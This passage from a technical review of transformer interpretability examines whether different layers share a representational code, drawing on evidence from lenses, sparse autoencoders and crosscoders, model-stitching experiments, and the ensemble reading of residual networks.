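Unlike CKA, this score changes if one layer's space is rotated relative to the other's. For example, if a two-dimensional stream has variances of 4 and 1 at one layer and 1 and 4 at another, the score is $8/17 \approx 0.47$, while CKA could still be 1. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two coordinates with such large values that they dominate the score. Without them, similarity declined smoothly with the distance between layers. Similarity often changed sharply at the last layer, which is another reason not to judge the middle layers by the final decoder.

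Smooth drift fits the finding that models tolerate swapping adjacent layers better than swapping distant ones. But it doesn't necessarily mean that old directions change their meaning. If layers keep writing new content into directions that previously had little variance, the covariance changes even when the content already in the stream keeps its original directions.

### How much does a separate map for each layer help?

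Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. It predicted the model's output better than the logit lens did in every model family they tested, and it was much less biased. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

The improvement could have come from the matrix $A_\ell$, the constant $b_\ell$, or both. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, separated the two in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Up to about depth 33 (33% of the way through the layers), the directions that the tuned lens assigned to tokens had a cosine similarity of around 0.9 with those of the logit lens. When the researchers removed $b_\ell$, the two lenses gave almost the same predictions. So in these layers the matrix had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant.

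So the tuned lens's success at early layers isn't evidence that those layers hold the same predictions in rotated form, or that they share coordinates with later layers. Belrose and colleagues initialize each map $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the stream unchanged. The map could stay close to the identity because training found nothing useful to extract. Neither lens gave meaningful readings of Sonnet 4.5 at these depths.

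### Does a map fitted at one layer work at another?

Belrose and colleagues applied the map fitted at each layer of Pythia 12B, unchanged, to all the other layers. They call the resulting rise in prediction loss the transfer penalty. The penalties were quite low overall and lowest between nearby layers, where perplexity usually rose only modestly. This is direct evidence for grade (a) over short distances.

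The penalties are harder to interpret when a map is moved across many layers, because the paper compares the map's loss at the new layer with its loss at its own layer, not with the loss of the new layer's own map. Suppose the map for layer 10 has a loss of 4.0 at layer 10 and 3.8 at layer 15, where the stream holds more information about the next token. The penalty is $-0.2$, which looks like perfect transfer. But if layer 15's own map has a loss of 3.2, using layer 10's map there raises the loss by 0.6. When a map is moved to an earlier layer, the penalty overstates the harm of using the wrong map, because the loss would rise even with the best possible map.

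This may partly explain an asymmetry in the results. Penalties were higher when a map moved from layers with the two very large coordinates to earlier layers without them than when it moved the other way. A map fitted where those coordinates are always large may depend on them, but moving it to an earlier layer would raise the penalty even without that dependence.

Maps also transferred better between layers whose streams varied along similar directions, with a rank correlation of $-0.78$ between transfer penalties and covariance scores. Both quantities depend on the distance between layers, which could produce much of this correlation. A more informative test would check whether, among pairs of layers equally far apart, those with more similar covariance still have lower penalties.

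The transfer results fit gradual drift better than a single space with fixed coordinates. They measure only what a decoder can extract about the next token. Feeding a fitted map's output into a later layer is a more demanding test, because that layer must compute with it.

### A lens based on what later layers do

Gurnee and colleagues calculate their map from the model itself instead of fitting it to predictions. For each layer, they work out how a small change in its residual stream would change the stream at the end of the model. They average this effect over a thousand texts, including the effects on later tokens, and call the result the Jacobian lens:

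$$\text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{LN}(\bar{J}_\ell h_\ell)), \qquad \bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

If we ignore attention between tokens, the quantity inside the average is a product of terms that appeared in the two-layer case:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell} = (I + J_L) \cdots (I + J_{\ell+2})(I + J_{\ell+1})$$

Each $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$'s update. If no later layer responded to the stream at layer $\ell$, the product would be the identity, and the Jacobian lens would equal the logit lens. The gap between the two lenses therefore reflects how much, on average, later layers transform what they receive.

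For each token in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens has a direction at each layer that tends to make the model output that token, immediately or later. The logit lens also has a direction for each token, but it is the same at every layer, so it can serve as a fixed reference. In Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine similarity between the two lenses' directions for the same token was close to 0 at around depth 38 and rose to about 0.7 over the next 20% of the layers. It necessarily approached 1 in the last few layers, because few layers remained to transform the representation.

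Cosines of 0 and 0.7 correspond to angles of 90° and about 46° from the reference, so for a typical token the directions at depths 38 and 58 must be at least 44° apart. Their cosine similarity is then at most about 0.71. A layer at depth 58 that read "France" along its own direction would pick up at most about 71% of a signal written along the direction at depth 38, and possibly much less.

Yet when Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to compare the full sets of token directions at different layers, they found one long block of similar layers from about depth 38 to depth 92. Across this block, the relations between tokens stay much the same (high CKA) while the directions change (low cosine similarity), which suggests a rotation. Because the Jacobian lens measures effects on the output, part of the change in direction may come from how the remaining layers respond rather than from how the stream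 encodes the concept. The researchers also sampled only 25 layers, which makes the block's edges look sharper than they are, and in some models the transitions were more gradual.

Whether one decoder can read every middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 therefore depends on where the middle begins. From about depth 62, the logit lens's readings moved steadily closer to those of the Jacobian lens and captured much of the same content. Between depths 38 and 58, the logit lens missed most of what the Jacobian lens found. One test question required the model to work out the planet Mars and then its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the logit lens gave meaningless fragments below depth 58.

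### Meaning without a prediction

A lens can also fail because a layer holds useful content that isn't yet a prediction. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and found that, in the second of their four proposed stages, the predictions hardly moved towards the final one. In other researchers' experiments, probes improve rapidly over the same layers, with steady gains in recovering where and when something happened. Lad and colleagues conclude that these layers build features without yet using them to make predictions.

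The probing results support the first part of this. The lens results are weaker evidence for the second part, because Lad and colleagues used the logit lens on models including GPT-2 and Pythia, where the tuned lens predicts better at the same depths. Some of the progress that the logit lens misses may be content that the final decoder can't read. However, the Sonnet 4.5 results show that a constant alone can improve a lens score, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the lenses to hidden predictions.

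A lens trained to predict the output can obscure what a layer is doing. On the question about Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from depth 38 onwards and ranked "Mars" below it. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts that required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found these concepts most reliably on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst. A decoder that predicts the next token well is therefore a poor test of whether layers share a code for other information.

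Most of what a layer writes also has little direct connection to the next token. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in the stream that would make the prediction worse fastest. At every layer, the update pointed away from that direction at least 95% of the time, so the layers tend to improve the prediction step by step. The cosine similarity was far larger than random vectors would give, but its size never exceeded 0.05, so the part of an update that lies along the gradient accounts for at most $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$ of the update's squared length.

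Some of this other content has to appear in a particular order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, 21 ranked first in the Jacobian lens at around depth 71, 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching activations from one run into another confirmed that the model used these values at the depths where the lens showed them. As in toy B, the layers that multiply by 2 have to run after those that produce 21, however well they share a code.

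### Do features keep their directions?

Lenses describe the stream in terms of vocabulary tokens. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of directions, called a dictionary, from a large sample of residual streams. It approximates each stream as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction and only a few of the strengths $a_i$ are above zero for any one token. The hope is that each direction represents a recognisable feature, such as legal language or the first digit of a page number.

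Lenses miss most of these features. After setting aside features that simply drive the next word, Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15% of the features at any layer of Sonnet 4.5 pointed clearly to a few vocabulary tokens through the Jacobian lens. Many of the others tracked syntax or formatting. The token directions active at a given moment explained at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions would explain. Even perfectly stable lens directions would therefore leave most of the residual stream untested.

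Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 10 is the same as one at layer 15. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on the residual streams of all layers. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. They had expected features to stay active once they switched on, because the residual stream carries content forward. In larger models, features were more often active at several layers. The overall results were similar when they applied tuned-lens maps before training the dictionary to allow for coordinates that drift between layers.

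This gives limited support to grade (a). If one direction is active at layer 6 for some tokens and at layer 12 for others, both layers use it for something. But a single dictionary can also hold separate features for separate layers. A feature may also become inactive while its direction is still present, because autoencoders allow only a few features to be active at once and stronger new content can displace older features.

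In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used a separate dictionary for each layer of Google's Gemma 2 and paired features across layers by the similarity of their learned weights. They found that features persist over several layers. Because the pairing relies on similar directions, it can detect features whose directions stay about the same but tends to miss any that rotate.

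Crosscoders avoid this problem. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength for all the layers it covers but a separate direction at each:

$$h_\ell \approx b_\ell + \sum_i a_i d_{i,\ell}$$

A crosscoder can therefore identify a feature even when its direction changes between layers, and comparing $d_{i,10}$ with $d_{i,15}$ shows how much it changes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, which models the MLPs' outputs instead of the stream's contents. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate direction for each. Both designs work whether or not the layers share coordinates, so their success isn't evidence for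 a common space.

Even a feature whose direction never changes may be weak evidence about the layers it passes through. If layer 8 writes a feature and layers 9 to 20 neither read nor change it, the residual stream still carries it forward, and a matching method will classify the feature as stable.

An experimenter could test whether layers use a feature or the residual stream merely carries it forward by examining what each layer adds to the stream. If layers 9 to 20 keep adding to the feature's direction, they are maintaining the feature. If removing that direction from layer 15's input changes what layer 15 adds, that layer is reading it. Repeating this at several depths would test whether the feature keeps the same function, as well as the same direction, across layers.

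### Decodable does not mean used

The main objection to all this evidence is that a decoder can find information the model never uses. The objection applies to lenses as well as probes, since a fitted map can pick up anything in the residual stream that correlates with the output.

Belrose and colleagues tested this by removing directions from the stream, replacing its value along a direction with the average over the dataset. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the tuned lens's prediction most, then for the next most important direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They then made the same change inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

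In Pythia 160M, they also checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's output changed in the same way. They replaced the content of the ten most important directions with content from another text. If this made "dog" more likely according to the lens, for example, the two agreed if "dog" also became more likely in the model's output. Agreement was higher at later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. These tests answer the objection for the directions the lens relies on most. But each test used a layer's own directions at that layer, so the tests don't show that a direction works at other depths.

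Gurnee and colleagues went further by swapping one concept for another. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the stream, it answered 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Later layers evidently use the intermediate concept to compute the answer.

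Several later computations can read the same concept. Exchanging "France" for "China" in the same way across prompts changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such exchanges succeeded in 42 of 48 tests with countries, but in none of the 48 with number words unless the strength of the change was doubled. Overall, 76 of 192 succeeded. For well-represented concepts, this is good evidence that middle layers write in a form that many later components can use, which is closer to grade (c) than anything a decoder alone can show. However, the directions were calculated separately for each layer, so an exchange across several layers doesn't require one fixed direction to work at all of them.

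The same study contains the clearest example of information that is decodable but mostly unused. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. The Jacobian lens showed the language's name about equally often whether the model had to name it, use it to answer a question, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers in the first two tasks. In the other two, the model still wrote fluent Spanish and detected the switch, so it mostly wasn't using the name there.

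A lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed essentially no numbers unless the model had to report the count or calculate with it. So even when a lens shows nothing at a middle layer, that layer may still have something in common with its neighbours.

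A concept can also play different roles at different depths. In 63 test items, a sentence hinted at something such as France, and the model had to name either it or something else of the same kind. Removing the direction for "France" between depths 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it between depths 38 and 54 barely affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name something else. The earlier layers apparently use the concept to rule out answers, and the later ones use it to produce the word. If these layers were reordered, one might still detect "France" in its input but use it in the wrong role.

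## Can a layer use the output of a distant layer?

A decoder only has to read content from the residual stream, but a layer has to compute with it. Stitching tests whether a layer can do this with a representation from somewhere else. It works like this:

1. Choose a source, such as the stream after layer 10, and a target, such as the input to layer 16.
2. Freeze the weights on both sides, so that neither side can adapt to the other.
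3. Connect them directly or through a small map $S$, usually a matrix plus a constant.
4. If there is a map, fit it while everything else stays fixed.
5. Run the combined network on new inputs and compare its loss or accuracy with the original's.

Skipping or repeating layers is stitching within one network, with the identity as the map. Sending layer 10's output straight to layer 16 skips layers 11 to 15. Sending layer 15's output back to layer 11 runs those five layers twice.

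In Llama 2 7B, perplexity began to rise significantly after only a few layer deletions, so identity stitching, which feeds one layer's output unchanged into a later layer, works well only over short distances in that model. Over longer distances, the output may represent content in directions the later layer wasn't trained to use, or it may lack content that the skipped layers would have added. A fitted map between the two layers can compensate for both problems.

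### Stitching between separate networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether different image classifiers capture the same visual information. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the first few layers of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, with those of other networks, and fitted a stitching layer between the two parts to reduce classification errors. One source network was trained on ImageNet, as AlexNet was, and another on Places, a collection of labelled scenes. The unmodified AlexNet misclassified 43% of ImageNet's test images.

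| Layers replaced | Error with ImageNet source | Error with Places source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 to 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 1 to 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 1 to 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 65% |

Without a fitted map, the error exceeded 99%, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes, as we would expect between separately trained networks.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured the stitching penalty, which is the extra loss that remains after finding the best map. If $A_{\le \ell}$ is the first $\ell$ layers of the source network and $B_{>\ell}$ is the rest of the target network, the penalty is

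$$\min_S \mathcal{L}(B_{>\ell} \circ S \circ A_{\le \ell}) - \mathcal{L}(B).$$

The researchers trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and stitched them at every depth. Stitching added at most 3 percentage points of error, or at most 5 when one network had learned its representations with labels and the other without. With an untrained source network, the added error was high, especially at later layers, so the stitching map could not replace the missing layers by itself. But when the researchers retrained the whole upper part of the target network, the results for trained and untrained sources were no longer distinguishable.

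Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of fitting the map. Direct matching makes the map's output as close as possible to the target's normal input. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the source's and target's vectors for the same inputs, it finds the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\|XM - Y\|_F.$$

Task loss matching instead adjusts the map to improve the combined network's final output, whatever vectors this requires in between.

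In ResNet-20, a small residual image classifier, task loss matching gave nearly full accuracy at most depths. The worst case in the experiments still kept 80% of the target network's accuracy. Direct matching worked well at many depths but collapsed at others. With no map, the stitched network's average cross-entropy was 4.69. Giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30, so the unmapped network was assigning high probability to wrong classes.

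Direct matching can fail because it weights each direction by its size. Like the similarity scores, it can miss a small but important feature such as the plural marker. Csiszárik and colleagues saw a related effect when they limited maps to a few directions. Choosing the directions with the most variance gave lower accuracy than choosing them by their effect on the output.

These studies joined networks at matching depths, so they provide little evidence about whether a layer can use the output of a distant one. Testing that requires stitching together distant layers of the same network.

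### Identity and linear maps in one transformer

*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) used linear maps to approximate the final representation in GPT-2 and BERT from intermediate layers, skipping the layers in between. The mapped vectors were far closer to the final representation than the unmapped intermediate vectors were. In language modelling, the maps also gave more accurate predictions across models of different sizes and architectures.

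Using the intermediate vector as it stands is the same as applying the identity, so the linear map's advantage seems to measure how far the coordinates change between the two depths. But for a residual network, we can work out exactly what the advantage contains. Let $u$ be the sum of the skipped layers' updates, so that $h_j = h_i + u$. If we fit $h_j$ from $h_i$ by least squares, with a constant, the best map is

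$$S(h_i) = h_i + U h_i + c,$$

where $U h_i + c$ is the best linear prediction of $u$. The map is therefore the identity plus a linear imitation of the missing layers. A change of coordinates is one of several things that this imitation can contain, depending on what $U$ does to the direction $v$ of some feature:

| What the skipped layers do | $Uv$ | Can a later layer still read $v$? |
|---|---|---|
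| Leave the feature alone | $0$ | Yes |
| Strengthen it by half | $0.5v$ | Yes |
| Copy it into a new direction $w$ | $w$ | Yes, but it may need the copy in $w$ |
| Move it to $w$ | $w - v$ | No |

Only the last row describes a change of coordinates, but the linear map would also fit better than the identity in the second and third rows, where the feature keeps its original direction. The constant $c$ improves the fit too, as it did for the tuned lens, but that improvement is not evidence about coordinates.

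A map without an explicit constant can still add one. If one of the stream's very large coordinates equals 100 for every token, a weight of 0.05 from it to another coordinate always adds 5 to that second coordinate.

Like the logit lens, the maps in *Jump to Conclusions* lead to the final representation, so they don't test whether the middle layers match each other. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) describes linear maps between any two layers, but these maps pass through a bottleneck only 1% as wide as the stream.

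In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the bottleneck would have about 40 directions. It could preserve content that matters for a particular prediction but would have to discard most of the rest, whereas a pure change of coordinates preserves everything. In stitching experiments on separately trained image networks, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that general affine maps nearly recovered the original accuracy, while reduced-rank maps did significantly worse.

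### Replacing a run of layers

If a linear map could replace several layers, a model could run faster. *ReplaceMe* (2025) describes a pruning method built on this idea. The method selects layers whose removal has little effect and replaces them with a fitted linear transformation, which it merges into the preceding layer so that the pruned model has no extra parameters. It can also replace several separate runs of layers, each with its own transformation.

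Merging the transformation into the preceding layer's output weights limits what it can do. Applying a matrix $T$ to that layer's whole output, $x + g(x)$, would give $Tx + Tg(x)$. Changing the output weights can produce $Tg(x)$ but not $Tx$, because the $x$ term is added without passing through those weights. A merged transformation can therefore adjust what the preceding layer adds, but it leaves the content from earlier layers in $x$ unchanged.

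If a model works well after such a replacement, the later layers can evidently still use much of the old content where it was, which would be evidence for common coordinates. But the method deliberately chooses the layers that the model can most easily do without, so a linear replacement for them is weak evidence about the other middle layers. Robustness to deletion would also make the replacement easier, because the transformation would have less damage to repair.

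### Separating new coordinates from missing computation

One way to separate the two is to start with the identity and allow the map to do a little more at each step. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, and stitching over five layers gives these results:

| Map | Loss | What the map can newly do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2.9 | Nothing |
| Identity plus a constant | 2.5 | Supply the average update |
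| Rotation plus a constant | 2.4 | Move content to other directions |
| Any matrix plus a constant | 2.1 | Strengthen, weaken and combine content |

The full linear map improves the loss by 0.8, of which 0.4 comes from the constant. Only 0.1 comes from allowing a rotation, which is the closest to a pure change of coordinates because it preserves the distances between token vectors. The other 0.3 requires the map to reproduce some of what the missing layers compute. The linear map fails to recover a further 0.1, which may come from non-linear computation or from information that attention brings from other tokens, since that information is not available to a map applied to one token at a time.

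The distinction between rotation and computation is not always clear. A layer that moves a plural marker from one direction to another does both. To confirm that the marker moved, an experimenter would have to check that the old direction no longer carries it, as in the last row of the earlier table. A fitted map can also exploit correlations. If plural subjects usually come with plural objects, the map may write "plural object" whenever the subject is plural, even though the skipped layers determine the object's number from the text.

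A useful baseline is how well a map performs from a poor source. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to quantify "unwanted learning" by the map. Within one transformer, we could also fit a map from the initial token embeddings to layer 16. If it performs nearly as well as a map from layer 10, the first ten layers contribute little to the layer 10 stitch's success.

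Another check is to fit the map on ordinary prose and test it on computer code. If only the coordinates differ between the layers, the same map should work for content that appears in both. A map that approximates the skipped layers' average computation on prose may fail on code that those layers would have processed differently.

### When stitching succeeds without a common representation

In the most familiar form of stitching, the experimenter trains the map on the task and takes good performance as a sign of similarity. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found a reason to doubt this in *Model Stitching*. They could stitch a late layer of one small ResNet into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suggested that the map was producing vectors that differed from the target's normal input but led to similar outputs.

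Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this within single networks. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, and then stitched each layer to every layer of the same network, including itself. Any reasonable measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Task loss matching did so only 64% of the time in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers. Direct matching always did, as it should, because the identity map reproduces a layer's own output exactly.

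To find out how the task-trained maps achieved high accuracy, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors separated the stitched vectors from the normal ones almost completely. This happened even in some stitches from a layer to itself, where the map started as the identity and training moved it away. The remaining layers still classified these unusual vectors correctly.

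Csiszárik and colleagues had already found that a network can tolerate changes to its internal representations. They stitched a trained network to itself and trained the connecting map both to preserve accuracy and to make its output less similar to the original representation. Similarity, measured by CKA, fell below 0.7 while accuracy hardly changed.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, went further by stitching together networks that used different information. In one experiment, they trained one ResNet-18 to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They then fed the colour network's representations into the digit network through a map trained to make each digit output stand for a colour. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every depth they tested, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits.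 The inputs contained no digits, so no information about shape could have leaked through.

They also tested stitching without a source network. They made ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to produce 6,000 examples around each vector. These artificial representations stitched successfully into a digit classifier. In an ImageNet classifier with a baseline accuracy of 76%, clustered noise reached 97% accuracy when they inserted it before the third residual block and 100% at later points, but only about 4% to 5% before either of the first two blocks.

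The networks in the colour experiment shared an architecture, a number of classes and representations that separated those classes well, but not the visual cues. Smith and colleagues think the separation explains most of the stitching's success, and stitching accuracy fell when they increased the noise around the artificial clusters. Clusters are enough because, if ten cluster centres are linearly independent, some linear map sends each of them to any destination we choose. The map can therefore send "red" to where the digit network represents "0", and "green" to where it represents "1", and the later layers will then classify them as those digits.

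A stitching map can also change what a representation means when both halves come from the same network. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was 8. The stitched network again matched the baseline, especially when they placed the map in later layers.

However, some stitches fail. When Smith and colleagues fed representations from a network trained on images with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 11% to 49%, depending on the depth, compared with a 76% baseline. The source network also did relatively poorly on its own task, so its classes may not have been well separated. A failed stitch doesn't prove that no suitable map exists, because training may not have found it.

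### Does the criticism apply to language models?

Most of these experiments use classifiers with ten classes, which makes it easy to assign new meanings with a map. Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear map with a constant term can send at most 4,097 points to arbitrary destinations. It therefore can't arbitrarily reassign all 32,000 tokens.

But in language models, a map trained on next-token loss has another loophole. It can write its prediction straight into the residual stream, and the residual connections will carry it to the final decoder. The later layers still run, but they needn't contribute anything. In a model with pre-normalisation, the map can even make them almost irrelevant by scaling up the stream. If it makes the stream 100 times as long, the later layers' updates keep their usual size, so their size relative to the stream falls to about a hundredth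 of what it was. The final normalisation then brings the stream back to a standard length.

In the limit, the stitched model is a lens with a fitted map at the source layer. The best task-trained stitch must therefore predict at least about as well as that lens, even if the later layers can use little of the source layer's output. A fair test would compare the stitch with the lens. If decoding layer 10 directly gives a loss of 3.2 and stitching it into layer 16 also gives 3.2, the result is not evidence that layers 16 to 32 can use layer 10's output.

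Direct matching avoids this problem because the map's output has to resemble the target's normal input in both length and direction. Balogh and Jelasity recommend it for similar reasons. When they progressively removed directions from a representation, the accuracy of directly matched stitches closely tracked how much information a simple classifier could still recover. The rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. They tested only image classifiers and say it would be useful to repeat the work in other domains.

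Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree that task-trained stitches can mislead, but they think direct matching can be too strict because it penalises differences in directions that the later layers ignore. They propose an intermediate method that also matches the activations in the layers after the stitch, up to the one before the output. This penalises the map less for differences that those layers remove.

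Athanasiadis and colleagues respond mainly with a way to check whether two networks rely on the same cues. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the source network represents it almost exactly like the original image. They then train the stitch to reproduce the target network's own responses to these artificial images, and test it on ordinary images. If the source recognises colour and the target recognises digits, an artificial image may have the right colour but no legible digit. The target's response to that image will then be a poor training goal, and the stitch will do badly on ordinary images. They report that this test exposes mismatches that standard stitching misses.

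The check is less useful for the question about middle layers. If two texts produce the same residual streams at every token after layer 10, they must produce the same streams after layer 15, because layers 11 to 15 receive no other input. A stitch from an earlier to a later layer of one network therefore passes the exact version of this check automatically. A stitch from a later to an earlier layer can fail it, because a distinction present after layer 10 may be lost by layer 15. Two texts can then have the same streams after layer 15 even though their streams differed after layer 10.

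The experiments with colours and digits show that a successful task-trained stitch is no evidence that two depths of one transformer encode their common information in the same way. They don't show that the two depths hold unrelated information, because the later stream is a function of the earlier one.

### Which results would support a shared space?

The best stitching evidence for grade (a), common coordinates, would be an identity map that works nearly as well as a directly matched linear map over a long distance within the middle. Adding a constant term to both maps would keep differences in the average stream from affecting the comparison. The result would be stronger if it held for several kinds of content, because next-token loss can be good even when other features are missing. If the identity map did much worse, the experimenter would still have to check whether features had moved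 or the skipped layers had only added to them.

For grade (b), the target layer has to do useful work on the distant state. One test feeds layer 10's output directly to layer 18, skipping layers 11 to 17, and runs the rest of the model. A second run replaces layer 18's update with its average over many texts. If the actual update gives a lower loss than the average one, layer 18 is responding usefully to the particular text, even though its input comes from eight layers below. This comparison avoids attributing to layer 18 the effect of later layers or of a constant they depend on. The test should use no map, or only a constant, because a more flexible map could translate the state or do some of the skipped layers' work. If layer 18 became useful only after a directly matched map, layer 10's output might contain enough information, but in a form that layer 18 could not use without the map.

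Neither result would establish grade (c), that layers use what the others wrote. When a stitch skips layers 11 to 17, layer 18 receives none of their updates, so success shows how well layer 18 works without them. It might have used content already present after layer 10, and might do the same in the intact model. Failure is also ambiguous, because layer 18 could be missing something that layer 17 normally writes or could be unable to read the older state. Testing grade (c) requires removing only layer 17's contribution from layer 18's normal input and checking whether the resulting change in layer 18's update makes the prediction worse.

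## How much of the tolerance comes from redundancy and self-repair?

Stitching tests whether two depths share a code. The evidence for redundancy and self-repair comes mostly from experiments that remove part of a network and measure how the rest responds. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted and reordered the layers of trained image classifiers, eight years before the experiments on Llama 2.

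### Counting paths

The classifiers were ResNets, which are chains of blocks. Each block contains a few layers with one residual connection around them, so it adds an update to its input, as a transformer layer does.

The signal can go through or around each block, so two blocks in a row give four paths, and $n$ blocks give $2^n$. Deleting a block removes the half of the paths that go through it. A network without residual connections has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

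Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which lacks residual connections, reduced it to guessing. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. With ten random blocks gone, the error rate was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of $2^{54}$ paths, or about a thousandth. (The paper gives a millionth, which appears to be a slip.)

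Short paths survive deletion best. If $d$ of $n$ blocks are gone, the share of surviving paths among those that go through exactly $k$ blocks is

$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves intact 34% of the paths that pass through five blocks, 10% of those through ten and 1.5% of those through 17. Veit and colleagues argue that the network relies mainly on paths of about these lengths, which would explain why it tolerates ten deletions but not twenty.

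"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" reports that when random pairs of blocks with matching dimensions were swapped, the error rose smoothly as more blocks were swapped. The paper concludes that the paths through the network don't depend strongly on each other and behave like an ensemble, whose performance declines gradually as members are removed. But gradual decline is weak evidence for this, because any sum of small errors produces it.

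Path counting also gives a reason for reordering to do less damage than deletion. Swapping two neighbouring blocks puts a quarter of the paths out of order, those that go through both blocks, while deleting one block removes half. Reversing ten blocks leaves 11 in 1,024 paths intact, those that go through at most one of the ten, while skipping all ten leaves 1 in 1,024. The finding that reordering is milder than skipping therefore fits both the ensemble picture and the shared-space explanation. However, the out-of-order paths still contribute to the output, and the count doesn't measure how much harm they do.

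*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports the ensemble reading in a different way. It describes a 14-layer network in which each block has ten residual functions in parallel. The network's error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version with 23 functions per block did somewhat worse, at 7.37%. The task evidently doesn't need 110 sequential steps. But these networks were parallel from the start of training, so their success doesn't show that layers trained in sequence are independent of each other.

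### The same results as evidence for a shared code

Path counting assumes that a shortened path still works. A path that skips block 5 gives block 6 a vector without block 5's update, and the path is useful only if block 6 can process that vector. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised this objection to the ensemble reading in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. Unless the blocks hardly respond to each other, the ensemble reading already depends on grade (b), the claim that a layer can process a state from another depth.

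Their own account is that the blocks within a stage, a run of blocks with the same dimensions, all refine one set of features. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$ and $A_i$ is the value it is heading towards, they require

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0,$$

so each block's output is an estimate of the same quantity, and later estimates are less noisy. Deleting a block then gives the next one a slightly worse estimate in the same code. Shuffling does limited damage because all the blocks in a stage read and write that code. Greff and colleagues allow that a network could learn to depend on a particular order of refinements, but they expect the effect to be moderate in many cases.

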